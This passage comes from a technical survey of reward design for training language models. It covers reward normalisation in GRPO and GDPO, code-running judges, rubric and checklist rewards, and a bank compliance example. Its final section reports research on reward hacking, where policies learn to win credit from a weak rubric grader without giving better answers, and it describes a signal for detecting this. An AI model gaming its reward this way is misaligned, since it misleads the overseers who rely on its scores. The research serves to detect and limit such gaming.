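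| Code and grader, each for its own kind | 84.5 | 72 |

Rewarding only the constraints that code could check made the model worse on CFBench than it was before training. About 78% of the constraints in the training data needed a grader instead, so the model got no reward for following them.

The combined reward also beat the finished Tülu 3 on IFEval. Tülu 3, which was trained on about 271,000 preference pairs as well as program checks, scored 79.7 in the same evaluation. The combined reward raised the AlpacaEval score from 7.9 to 22.0, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues had seen a fall. But their model had already been through preference training, so its score had more room to fall. The finished Tülu 3 still scores higher on AlpacaEval, at 39.9.

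Grading with QwQ-32B took eight GPUs and about 80% of the time of each training step. A 7-billion-parameter grader trained on QwQ-32B's verdicts needed only one GPU, and the policy trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval.

### TIR-Judge: a grader that runs code

RewardAgent and VerIF fix in advance which constraints go to code. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a judge, TIR-Judge, to decide for itself when to write and run Python. Its training reward is

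R = correct × (0.1 + 0.9 × clean)

"Correct" is 1 if the judge prefers the right answer. "Clean" is 1 if the judge's output has the required format and its code runs without errors in at most three calls. A wrong verdict therefore earns nothing, and a correct one reached through faulty code earns 0.1. For prompts about safety or general helpfulness, the format counts as correct only if the judge runs no code.

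In one test case, a user asked for a letter entirely in capitals with at least 40 uses of the letter O. TIR-Judge counted 58 in the first answer and 60 in the second, but found lower-case letters in the second, so it chose the first. Qwen3-8B, the model TIR-Judge was built from, counted by reading. It got 23 for the first and 20 for the second, concluded that the second had more, and wrongly chose it.

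Access to Python was not enough without training. These are the accuracies on pairs of answers to IFEval instructions, for judges with 8 billion parameters:

| Judge | Scores each answer alone | Compares two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-8B with Python | 34.0% | 60.8% |
| TIR-Judge | 83.0% | 85.7% |

This version of TIR-Judge first imitated about 10,000 successful judgements by Gemini 2.5 Flash. A version that learned only from its own attempts scored 77.8% and 80.8%.

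The advantage is smaller on a harder test. In the precise instruction category of RewardBench 2, TIR-Judge scored 58.1 and Claude Opus 4 scored 41.9, but the best Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which has the same number of parameters as TIR-Judge and runs no code, scored 66.2. Xu and colleagues used TIR-Judge to select among finished answers and left using it to train a policy for future work.

### When the scales don't match

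Adding a pass-or-fail check to a continuous score is delicate in GRPO, because the algorithm adds first and normalises afterwards. Suppose the bank limits answers to 100 words, gives 1 point for keeping to the limit and adds a preference score. The policy writes four answers:

| Answer | Within the limit | Preference score | Advantage from the sum | The same, with preference scores divided by 100 |
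|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, poor | 1 | 2 | −1.21 | 0.96 |
| B: short, good | 1 | 6 | 0.73 | 1.04 |
| C: long, fair | 0 | 4 | −0.73 | −1.04 |
| D: long, excellent | 0 | 8 | 1.21 | −0.96 |

How strictly training enforces the rule depends on the scale of the preference scores. On the original scale, training pushes hardest towards D, which breaks the rule. Dividing the scores by 100 leaves the preference model's rankings unchanged, but training now pushes strongly away from D, and the difference in quality between A and B has almost no effect.

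Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out a second problem, which is that GRPO can give the policy the same push for following one rule as for following two. With two yes-or-no rules and two answers, suppose the first answer breaks both rules. The totals are 0 and 1 if the second answer follows one rule, and 0 and 2 if it follows both. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and 1 in either case.

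Their method, GDPO, reverses the order of the steps. It normalises each reward within the group and only then adds them:

A = Σ w_k · (r_k − mean of r_k) / (standard deviation of r_k)

A final step rescales the results across the whole training batch, so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Before that step, the second answer above gets 1 for following one rule and 2 for following both. (Liu and colleagues print 0.71 and 1.41 because they use the sample standard deviation.)

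For the bank's four answers, GDPO with equal weights gives advantages of −0.34, 1.45, −1.45 and 0.34, whatever the units of the preference score. B is now clearly ahead, but D still scores higher than A, so the word limit isn't strict. In this group, the check would need a weight above 1.34 to put both short answers first. Normalising can also magnify noise, since preference scores of 5.02, 5.06, 5.04 and 5.08 would produce the same advantages as 2, 6, 4 and 8.

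GDPO doesn't recover every lost distinction either. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers that each satisfy exactly one of two rules, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero. They say GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, but with equal weights it wouldn't, because every answer that passes one rule fails the other and its two normalised rewards cancel.

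### What GDPO changed in practice

The experiment closest to the bank's case trained models to call software tools, using a format check worth 0 or 1 and a correctness score from −3 to 3. Averaged over five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO reached 30.2% accuracy and 76.3% correct formatting, while GDPO reached 32.8% and 80.7%. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as some developers do, gave 29.3% accuracy but no correct formatting.

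In mathematics, the two rewards were for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). These are the results of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME, a set of competition problems:

| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
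| GDPO, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO kept to the limit better than GRPO on all five mathematics benchmarks. Its accuracy gains were less consistent, and GRPO was slightly more accurate on two of the five with this model.

The last two rows use a gate that withholds the length reward from wrong answers. Liu and colleagues had first tried to prioritize correctness by lowering the weight on length to 0.75 and then 0.5, but this had little effect because length was much easier to learn. The gate worked better, though it led to more long answers.

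Other researchers have also used GDPO. *APE* (2026) uses it to train models that improve prompts for image generation, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it for a search agent.

### Rules that code can't settle

Every method here works best on rules about surface features of the text. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many of the constraints people set are hard to check, and that their own constraints can seem contrived.

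A program can check most of the bank's APR rule. It can find the percentage and compare it with the bank's current rates, which a labeller choosing between two answers might not do. Deciding whether the customer was asking about a loan still takes a classifier.

A program can't reliably check the rule "Never imply that a loan will be approved". One that searches for "approved" would reject "I can't say whether you'll be approved", which is what the assistant should say, and pass any promise that avoids the word. A longer list of banned phrases would catch more promises, but a policy trained against the list could learn to imply approval in words that aren't on it. A judge with access to Python has no advantage here either. When Xu and colleagues trained a version of TIR-Judge without code, it did slightly better on chat and safety.

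A grader that judges meaning can still provide a useful training signal. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports large gains in instruction following from generated checklists and a language model that checks responses against them, with no program checks during training. But the bank can only estimate how often such a grader is wrong, while it can prove that a word counter is correct.

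## Rubrics as Rewards: written criteria for each prompt

The checklists in Soft-SVeRL are a simple kind of rubric, a written list of criteria for judging answers to one prompt. OpenAI's rule-based rewards apply the same statements to every request of a given type, but a rubric can also include criteria specific to a single question. If a customer asks about spreading a car loan over seven years instead of four, the rubric can require the answer to mention the extra interest. A rubric can include both strict rules and graded qualities, but the developer still has to combine the judgments into one number.

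### From a reference answer to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on medical and scientific questions that no program can check. They work at the data company Scale AI, and their paper appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference. For about 20,000 prompts in each field, an OpenAI model read the question and a reference answer and wrote the criteria. Its instructions asked for 7 to 20 per prompt, and the average was about 7.5. Each criterion has one of four labels:

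- Essential: a critical fact or safety check
- Important: key reasoning or completeness
- Optional: helpful style or extra depth
- Pitfall: a common mistake or omission

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly can cause harm. The rubric has one Essential criterion for the formula and another for the safe dose. Criteria labelled Important cover the arithmetic, the patient's data and the reason for a partial correction.

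A rubric written this way can be wrong if the reference answer is wrong or the model misreads it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes two safeguards. Several models write checklists independently, and another model merges the checklists, keeping only the items that most of them agree on. The rubric writer also has to confirm that the reference answer meets every essential item, since an item it fails to meet is faulty.

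During training, the policy (Qwen2.5-7B) writes 16 answers to each prompt, GPT-4o mini grades them and GRPO updates the policy. Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning the rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the grader gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and the reward is the share of the available weight that the answer earns:

reward = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. The weights are 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall criteria. Pitfalls are worded positively here, as in "avoids misinformation", so an answer earns the weight by avoiding the mistake.

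In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the whole rubric with its labels and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10, which is rescaled to between 0 and 1.

### A bank rubric scored both ways

Here is a short rubric for the question about a car loan, with verdicts on a plain answer that states the APR (A) and a clearer one that omits it (B):

| Criterion | Label | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
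| States the APR | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains the monthly payment | Important | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Explains how the loan's length affects its cost | Important | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Gives a worked example | Optional | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids promising approval | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

The weights add up to 3.6. A scores 1.9, for a reward of 0.53, and B scores 2.6, for a reward of 0.72, so B ranks first even though it breaks the rule. For A to rank first, the APR criterion would need a weight above 1.7.

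The implicit reward has no formula because it depends on how the grader weighs the criteria. If the grader treats the missing APR as disqualifying, it might rate A at 6 and B at 3, or 0.6 and 0.3 after dividing by 10. But its instructions are only to consider the criteria as a whole and to give a lower score to an answer that violates several of them. A fails three criteria and B only one, so a grader could reasonably rate A at 5 and B at 8.

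The prompt for writing medical rubrics defines an Essential criterion as one whose absence makes the answer invalid, but the weighted sum doesn't enforce this. With the average mix of criteria in the medical dataset, an answer that misses one Essential item loses about 18% of the reward. An answer to the bicarbonate question that recommended giving the full 780 at once could still earn about half the total credit through its formula, arithmetic, use of the patient's data and interpretation of the test results.

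### Results on HealthBench

For their most detailed comparison, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench and tested on 1,000 others, grading the answers with the benchmark's physician-written criteria. All the rubric methods in this table used implicit aggregation.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader gives a rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
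| The same, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Synthetic rubrics, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Synthetic rubrics, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Most of the improvement over the plain grader came from the reference answer. Adding it to the grader's prompt raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning it into a rubric added another 4.2. Without a reference answer, rubrics scored only 0.3 points higher than the grader that had one. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" that grader, but a gap this small doesn't support that. Synthetic rubrics scored 1.1 points higher than human ones, but this is also weak evidence that they are better. Another table in the paper lists 37.2% for what appears to be the same kind of synthetic rubric, so results may vary by about a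 point between runs.

The labels made little difference. Removing them raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing the Pitfall criteria didn't change the original score, and keeping only the Essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. The labels may have mattered little because HealthBench itself adds up points for each criterion. A policy that never missed an essential fact would get no special credit for it, so the benchmark isn't a good test of whether labels help enforce strict rules.

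Gunjal and colleagues also tried using the same four criteria for every prompt, which were that answers should be correct, complete, concise and helpful. This did worse than writing a rubric for each prompt. This result doesn't count against a fixed rule such as the bank's, because "states the APR" is far more specific than "is helpful".

Rubrics helped graders of every size that Gunjal and colleagues tested, and the smallest gained the most. With a 7-billion-parameter grader, the trained policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without them. But in *Soft-SVeRL*, even good checklists brought essentially no improvement when the untrained policy was used as a fixed grader. Stronger graders worked much better.

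*Rubrics as Rewards* does not include a Bradley-Terry reward model among its baselines. The table compares ways of instructing a grader, so it doesn't show whether a grader with a rubric is a better source of reward than a model trained on preferences.

### Checklists against trained reward models

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared checklists written from the instruction alone with checklists written after reading sample answers. For the second kind, they took 130,000 instructions from WildChat and had four small models answer each one. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model read these answers, which varied in quality, and listed the ways an answer could fail, each as a yes-or-no question with an importance score from 0 to 100. Checklists written from the instruction alone tended to repeat it, and policies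 trained with them did worse on two of three tests of instruction following.

The same Qwen model then graded two answers from the policy, scoring each checklist item from 0 to 100. It scored each item 25 times and took the average. If code could check an item exactly, a program also gave it 0 or 100, and that score was averaged with the grader's. The answer with the higher weighted average across items became the chosen answer in a DPO pair. Viswanathan and colleagues kept the 40% of pairs whose answers differed most on at least one item.

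The baselines instead used a trained reward model to pick the chosen answer, either ArmoRM or a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model from 2024. They kept the 40% of pairs with the largest score differences. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct throughout.

| Source of the labels | IFEval, all constraints met | FollowBench, all constraints met | InFoBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 33.5 |
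| Skywork | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 37.6 |
| Same grader, no checklist | 68.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 28.8 |
| Grader with checklist | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 36.2 |

Both reward models made the policy worse at meeting all of a prompt's constraints at once, but the checklist did not. On IFEval, the checklist only preserved the policy's ability under the strict scoring shown here. Its clearest gain was on FollowBench, where the constraints also cover content, style and the situation described. Skywork was much better than the checklist for general chat, so the claim in the paper's title holds for explicit instructions but not for open-ended quality.

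The checklist was also worse at predicting which answer people prefer. On RewardBench's safety tasks it was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork and 90.5% for ArmoRM. Razin and colleagues found that training with a less accurate reward model can still produce a better language model, but Viswanathan and colleagues say that their method is no substitute for safety training.

The bank has a related problem, because a checklist drawn from a customer's question contains what the customer wants, and few customers ask for a regulatory disclosure. The bank would have to add its own rules to every list. After early policies learned to write overviews of an answer instead of the answer itself, Viswanathan and colleagues similarly added one item, with full weight, to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the request directly and in a suitable tone.

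### Learning the criteria from preference pairs

A model can also learn to write rubrics from preference data. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer, and asked for criteria that explained the choice. The model wrote "hard rules" for explicit requirements in the prompt and "principles" for broader qualities such as sound reasoning. It then judged the same pair using its rubric, and they discarded the rubric if its verdict did not match the label.

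Rubric-RM consists of two models trained on the remaining data. One writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and the other uses it to choose between two answers. The comparisons therefore train models to write and apply criteria, instead of training one to give a score with no stated reason.

The answer pairs for the medical and scientific questions had no human labels. Liu and colleagues ranked those answers with existing reward models, including one from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, so the rubrics for those questions were explanations of choices made by a Bradley-Terry model.

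Rubric-RM trains its rubric writer and grader separately, by imitation. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rubric-ARM, which trains the two together with GRPO. While the writer is fixed, the grader receives a reward of 1 for choosing the answer labeled as preferred, plus a bonus for addressing every criterion in the required format. While the grader is fixed, the writer receives a reward of 1 for each rubric that leads the grader to the right choice. The two phases then repeat.

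When Xu and colleagues trained the rubric writer before the grader instead of after it, accuracy on RewardBench 2's precise instructions fell from 41.9 to 24.4. They attribute the drop to the noisy signal the writer gets when it generates very different rubrics for a grader that can't yet use them. Removing the format bonus lowered accuracy almost as much, to 25.6, which suggests that the grader skips criteria without it.

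One test question asks whether a thumb war is violent. The word "war" misled two other graders. One preferred an answer about armed conflict, and the other never reached a decision. Rubric-ARM first wrote a hard rule that the answer must address thumb wars, and then chose correctly.

Both systems choose between two answers, whereas Rubric-ARROW (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) scores each answer separately, so GRPO can use the scores directly. Yes-or-no verdicts often give two answers the same total, so Rubric-ARROW replaces each verdict with the grader's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". A criterion with a 90% probability of "true" contributes 0.8, and one with a 60% probability contributes 0.2.

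Preference labels show which answer is better but not what score it should get, so the training reward depends on whether the scores put the two answers in the right order. The grader scores each answer in a pair several times. A score counts as correct if it is above the other answer's average for the preferred answer, or below it for the rejected one. The rubric writer gets a reward when the preferred answer scores higher, minus a penalty for long or repetitive rubrics.

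The probabilities were only sometimes useful for breaking ties. On pairs from InFoBench, they broke 98 of 140 ties correctly, compared with 63 for random probabilities. On pairs from another instruction benchmark, they broke 68 of 115 correctly, compared with 67 for random probabilities. They also preserved most of the verdicts that were already right, which the random ones did not.

DeepSeek-GRM, a 2025 reward model from DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, reads the question and the candidate answers, writes its own principles for judging the answers, critiques them against those principles and gives each a score. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for scores that agree with the known preference. At test time, it can repeat the process with new principles and add up the scores, which allows finer distinctions than a single rating.

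In all of these systems, a criterion counts as good if it helps reproduce the labels, which is a problem if labellers miss violations. When the bank's labellers prefer a clear answer without an APR, a rubric that makes the APR decisive contradicts their label, so Liu and colleagues' filter would discard it and Rubric-ARM would give it no reward. But the bank can read the criteria in a rubric, which it can't do with a bare score, so a compliance officer could notice that the APR is missing and add it.

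### Rubric models against Skywork

Jiang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison with a trained reward model, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and changing only the source of the reward. The Skywork model they used also dates from 2024.

| Reward | IFEval, all constraints met | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
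| Skywork | 72.3 | 50.5 | 45.6 |
| Rubric-ARROW before reinforcement learning | 74.5 | 51.4 | 44.9 |
| Rubric-ARROW | 76.2 | 50.9 | 49.3 |

Rubric-ARROW averaged 65.4 over the two benchmarks, including IFEval's other measures, while Skywork averaged 63.0. Unlike the checklists, Rubric-ARROW improved instruction following without falling behind on chat. A version trained only to imitate existing rubrics and verdicts scored 63.6, so most of the advantage over Skywork came from the later training on preference pairs.

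Rubric-ARM's results look stronger, but the comparison is less controlled. After DPO with its labels, the same starting model met every constraint on 76.0% of IFEval prompts and scored 47.1 on AlpacaEval. The Skywork figures reported alongside, 68.0% and 44.8, come from Viswanathan and colleagues' experiment, so the training prompts and other settings may have differed.

On strict instructions, the best Bradley-Terry model is still a much better judge than the rubric-based models. In RewardBench 2's precise instruction category, the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 model scores 66.2 without writing any criteria, compared with 34.4 for Rubric-RM, 41.9 for Rubric-ARM and 42.9 for Rubric-ARROW. The test conditions seem similar, since Gemini 2.5 Flash gets similar scores in Xu and colleagues' table and the Skywork team's. The gap may have more to do with data than with method, since Skywork-Reward-V2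 owes much of its strength to carefully selected preference pairs. Rubrics beat reward models from 2024 on explicit instructions, but none of these papers trains a policy with Skywork-Reward-V2 for comparison, so there is no equivalent result against the best current reward models.

### Vetoes, caps and grouped criteria

The grader had already detected the missing APR, so better rubrics would not have changed the order of the bank's two answers. The error came from the sum, which allows the same trade-offs as the earlier sums. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation.

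A veto is the simplest remedy. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary rubric reward by the verdict on each hard criterion:

reward = rubric score × s_1 × s_2 × …

where each s is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. With the APR as a hard criterion, B's reward falls from 0.72 to 0 and A keeps its 0.53. *CARE* uses this for criteria that guard against reward hacking, but the formula works for any rule. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, a confirmed Pitfall violation similarly cancels the credit for the final answer and for the positive criteria.

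*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies the veto to a preference reward that can be negative. A violation reduces a positive reward to zero and leaves a negative one unchanged. Avoiding a violation earns nothing extra, so the policy is not rewarded just for avoiding known exploits. This veto would be too lenient for the bank, because a clear answer that omits the APR would get 0, while a badly written answer that states it might get −0.8.

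Rubicon, a model trained on a large collection of rubrics in 2025, combined a veto with saturation. Failing a critical criterion cancels the credit from all the others. Saturation means that an answer earns less for improving a quality it is already good at, so the policy can't make up for weaknesses by excelling at one thing. The bank could use a simple version of saturation by capping the total credit for the two explanations and the worked example at 0.8. B would then earn 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, less than A's 1.9. The cap enforces the rule because it is lower than the weight on the APR, but an answer that already has both explanations gains nothing from adding the example.

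These rules protect only what the rubric covers. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that Rubicon scored higher than its starting model on several open-ended benchmarks but lower on IFEval and IFBench. Training the same starting model with rubrics written for each prompt and program checks for the hard constraints improved its scores on every benchmark tested. The two models also had different training data, so the program checks may not explain the whole difference.

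Another option is to make one criterion's credit depend on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes groups of criteria that earn credit only if all of them hold. These groups need to be chosen carefully, because if the bank put the APR and both explanations in one group worth 2.4, A would fail the group too and score 0.25, behind B's 0.33. Adding the APR requirement separately to each explanation and to the example ("states the APR and explains the monthly payment") would work better, giving A 0.53 and B 0.25. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) builds such dependencies into a graph for each rubric and adjusts the criterion scores accordingly before adding them up.

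### Scoring a rubric like an exam

A weighted sum also doesn't show which criteria an answer met, since meeting any two of three equally weighted criteria earns the same reward. Item response theory, long used to score exams, can tell such answers apart. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats each criterion as an exam question and estimates an answer's quality from which criteria it passes and fails.

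Each answer has an unknown quality z, and each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The chance that the answer meets the criterion is

P(pass) = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, the one behind Thurstone's 1927 model of comparisons. When z equals b, the chance is 50%. The larger a is, the more sharply the criterion separates good answers from poor ones. If the logistic curve replaced the normal one and every a were 1, the formula would become σ(z − b), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with the criterion's difficulty in place of the second answer's score.

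A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and continues to train on new verdicts as the policy changes. The reward is the most probable value of the quality z, given all the verdicts and a normal prior centered on zero.

With three criteria of difficulty −1, 0 and 1, a discrimination of 1 and a prior variance of 1, an answer that meets the two easier criteria scores 0.34, and one that meets the two harder criteria scores 0.25. The second answer scores lower because, under this model, failing an easy criterion is stronger evidence of a poor answer than failing a hard one.

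This assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality, so that a better answer is more likely to meet every one of them. A strict rule may not fit. Whether an answer states the APR could have almost nothing to do with how well it explains the loan, and the APR criterion would then have a low discrimination. Consider a rubric with the APR at a = 0.2 and two clarity criteria at a = 1, all with a difficulty of 0:

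| Answer | Weighted sum, APR worth 10 points and the others 1 each | Item-response reward |
|---|---|---|
| States the APR, meets one clarity criterion | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Omits the APR, meets both clarity criteria | 0.17 | 0.67 |

The bank's points don't enter the calculation. Yazdani and colleagues note that points specify how much a criterion should count, while their method measures how informative its verdict is about the shared quality. Meeting another criterion always raises the reward, so a violation still lowers it, but the bank can't set by how much. If clearer answers were less likely to state the APR, the model couldn't represent that, because a must be positive.

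The assumption fits ordinary rubrics reasonably well. On the four medical, scientific and general datasets that Yazdani and colleagues used, the estimated quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of verdicts. They suggest that rubrics with explicit trade-offs may need more than one quality.

With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on the item-response reward increased the share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points over the weighted sum. With two other models, the differences were −0.2 and 0.1 points. Each setting had only one training run, so the evidence that the method trains better policies is weak. The evidence that it reduces grading is more convincing. By choosing the most informative criteria for each group of answers, the method used about half as many verdicts and came within 0.1 points of the weighted sum with full grading.

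Other methods keep the weighted sum but change the weights during training. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose POW3R, which evaluates with human weights but trains with more weight on criteria where the current policy's answers differ. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) instead uses the rubric to find underdeveloped abilities and train those specifically, with gains of up to 7.4 points on scientific questions. Both could help a policy that rarely states the APR, as long as some of its answers state it.

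The bank could leave its strict rules out of the item-response model, estimate quality from the other criteria, and then veto any answer that breaks one. The veto would need to give violations a fixed reward lower than any compliant answer could receive, like the −10 in the Qwen team's gate. Multiplying by zero would not work because estimated quality can be negative, so a rule-breaking answer with an estimate of −0.5, for example, would rise to 0.

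## What happens when a policy is trained hard against a rubric

A veto works only if the grader notices the violation, and a rubric improves answers only if it covers what makes them good. Reinforcement learning makes both conditions harder to meet, because the policy keeps trying new answers and learns to repeat whatever scores well. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how far a policy's score can rise without its answers getting better.

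### Checking the grader with a stronger panel

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained models in much the same way as Gunjal and colleagues, who developed Rubrics as Rewards there. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy and about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific prompts, each with its own rubric. One grader supplied the reward. In half the main runs this was GPT-4o mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, and in the other half it was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run.

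A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but never affected training. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. Every 25 training steps, the grader and the panel applied the same rubrics to the policy's answers to 300 test prompts in each field. The main measure is

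exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

A criterion is newly credited if the bank's grader accepts it now but didn't at the previous check. It counts as exploited only if all three panel models reject it. If the grader newly credited ten equally weighted criteria and four of them were exploited, the rate would be 40%.

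| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Part of the initial 39% exploitation rate is probably ordinary noise, because verdicts that have just changed include many borderline cases. Across all medical criteria, GPT-4o mini wrongly credited only about 10% before training. The exploitation rate can also rise because genuine improvements run out, even if false credits don't become more common. The scores are clearer evidence of reward hacking. GPT-4o mini's reward kept rising until about the end of training, but the panel's score for the same medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Larger policies gave better answers, but with GPT-4o mini as the grader, their exploitation rate also started near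 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

Some of the rejections that remained with GPT-OSS-120B (15–28%) may be disagreements between equally good graders. On a separate set of answers labelled by medical and scientific experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel models did. GPT-4o mini matched the experts less well than GPT-OSS-120B or any of the panel models.

HealthBench, which has its own physician-written criteria, showed the same divergence between the two medical runs:

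| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

With GPT-4o mini as the grader, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost about 19% of what it had gained. Mahmoud and colleagues report a 25% loss, which doesn't match their own scores. Even the weaker grader produced a better model than no training, so the damage came from training too long.

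### What graders wrongly accept

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the grader gave new credit but the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds. The examples here apply these three kinds to the bank.

| Error | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | States the APR and the total cost | Gives only the APR |
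| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Says that approval is not guaranteed | "We will review your application" |
| Accepting something related but different | 29.4% | States the APR | "Our rates are competitive" |

GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. The proportions also barely changed during training.

The most common specific error, at 32.9%, was accepting a response that met only one of the two requirements in a criterion. A combined criterion such as "states the APR and explains the monthly payment" is meant to stop a clear explanation from making up for a missing APR, but it fails if the grader accepts the explanation alone. The bank could have the grader judge each requirement separately and use code to combine the verdicts.

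### A warning sign without the panel

Running three frontier models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the prompt, had the policy write answers, and then calculated how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric:

gap = average per token of log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, rubric)

The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy increasingly answers as if it had seen the rubric. In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and it was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training reward did not signal this peak in the runs with GPT-4o mini.

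Putting the rubric in the prompt also worked far better than training. The panel gave the untrained medical model 0.75 with the criteria in its prompt, twice the best score from training with GPT-4o mini without the criteria in the prompt. The bank could put its fixed rules in every prompt, though nobody can write a rubric for every question a customer might ask.

### A good grader with an incomplete rubric

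Suppose the bank's rubric requires an answer to state the APR, explain the monthly payment and avoid promising approval. One answer might say only that rates are competitive, and the grader might wrongly credit it with stating the APR. A better grader or a program check could correct that error. Another answer might meet all three criteria but also invent a fee waiver for early repayment and add four paragraphs about mortgages. The grader would correctly give it full marks, because the rubric doesn't penalize false claims or padding. To fix this, the bank would have to add criteria or a score for overall quality.

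Mahmoud and colleagues found this second problem in the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B. They asked the three panel models to compare its answers with those of the starting model, once with the rubric and once without. On 432 prompts where both comparisons had a clear winner, the panel preferred the trained model 86% of the time with the rubric, and the starting model 82% of the time without it. (The paper's text gives 78% for the second figure.) These are the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7:

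| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should contain. During training, the share of "include" criteria that answers met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of "avoid" criteria they met fell from 52% to 50%. Safety disclaimers increased most, and the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

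Longer answers contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false had almost no correlation with how many "include" criteria an answer met. The loss of accuracy may therefore come mostly from answers making more claims. In the comparison without a rubric, the judges were also instructed to count false claims and mark down long lists with errors, which favours shorter answers. All three judges found a decline, but its size is uncertain because no people compared the two models' answers.

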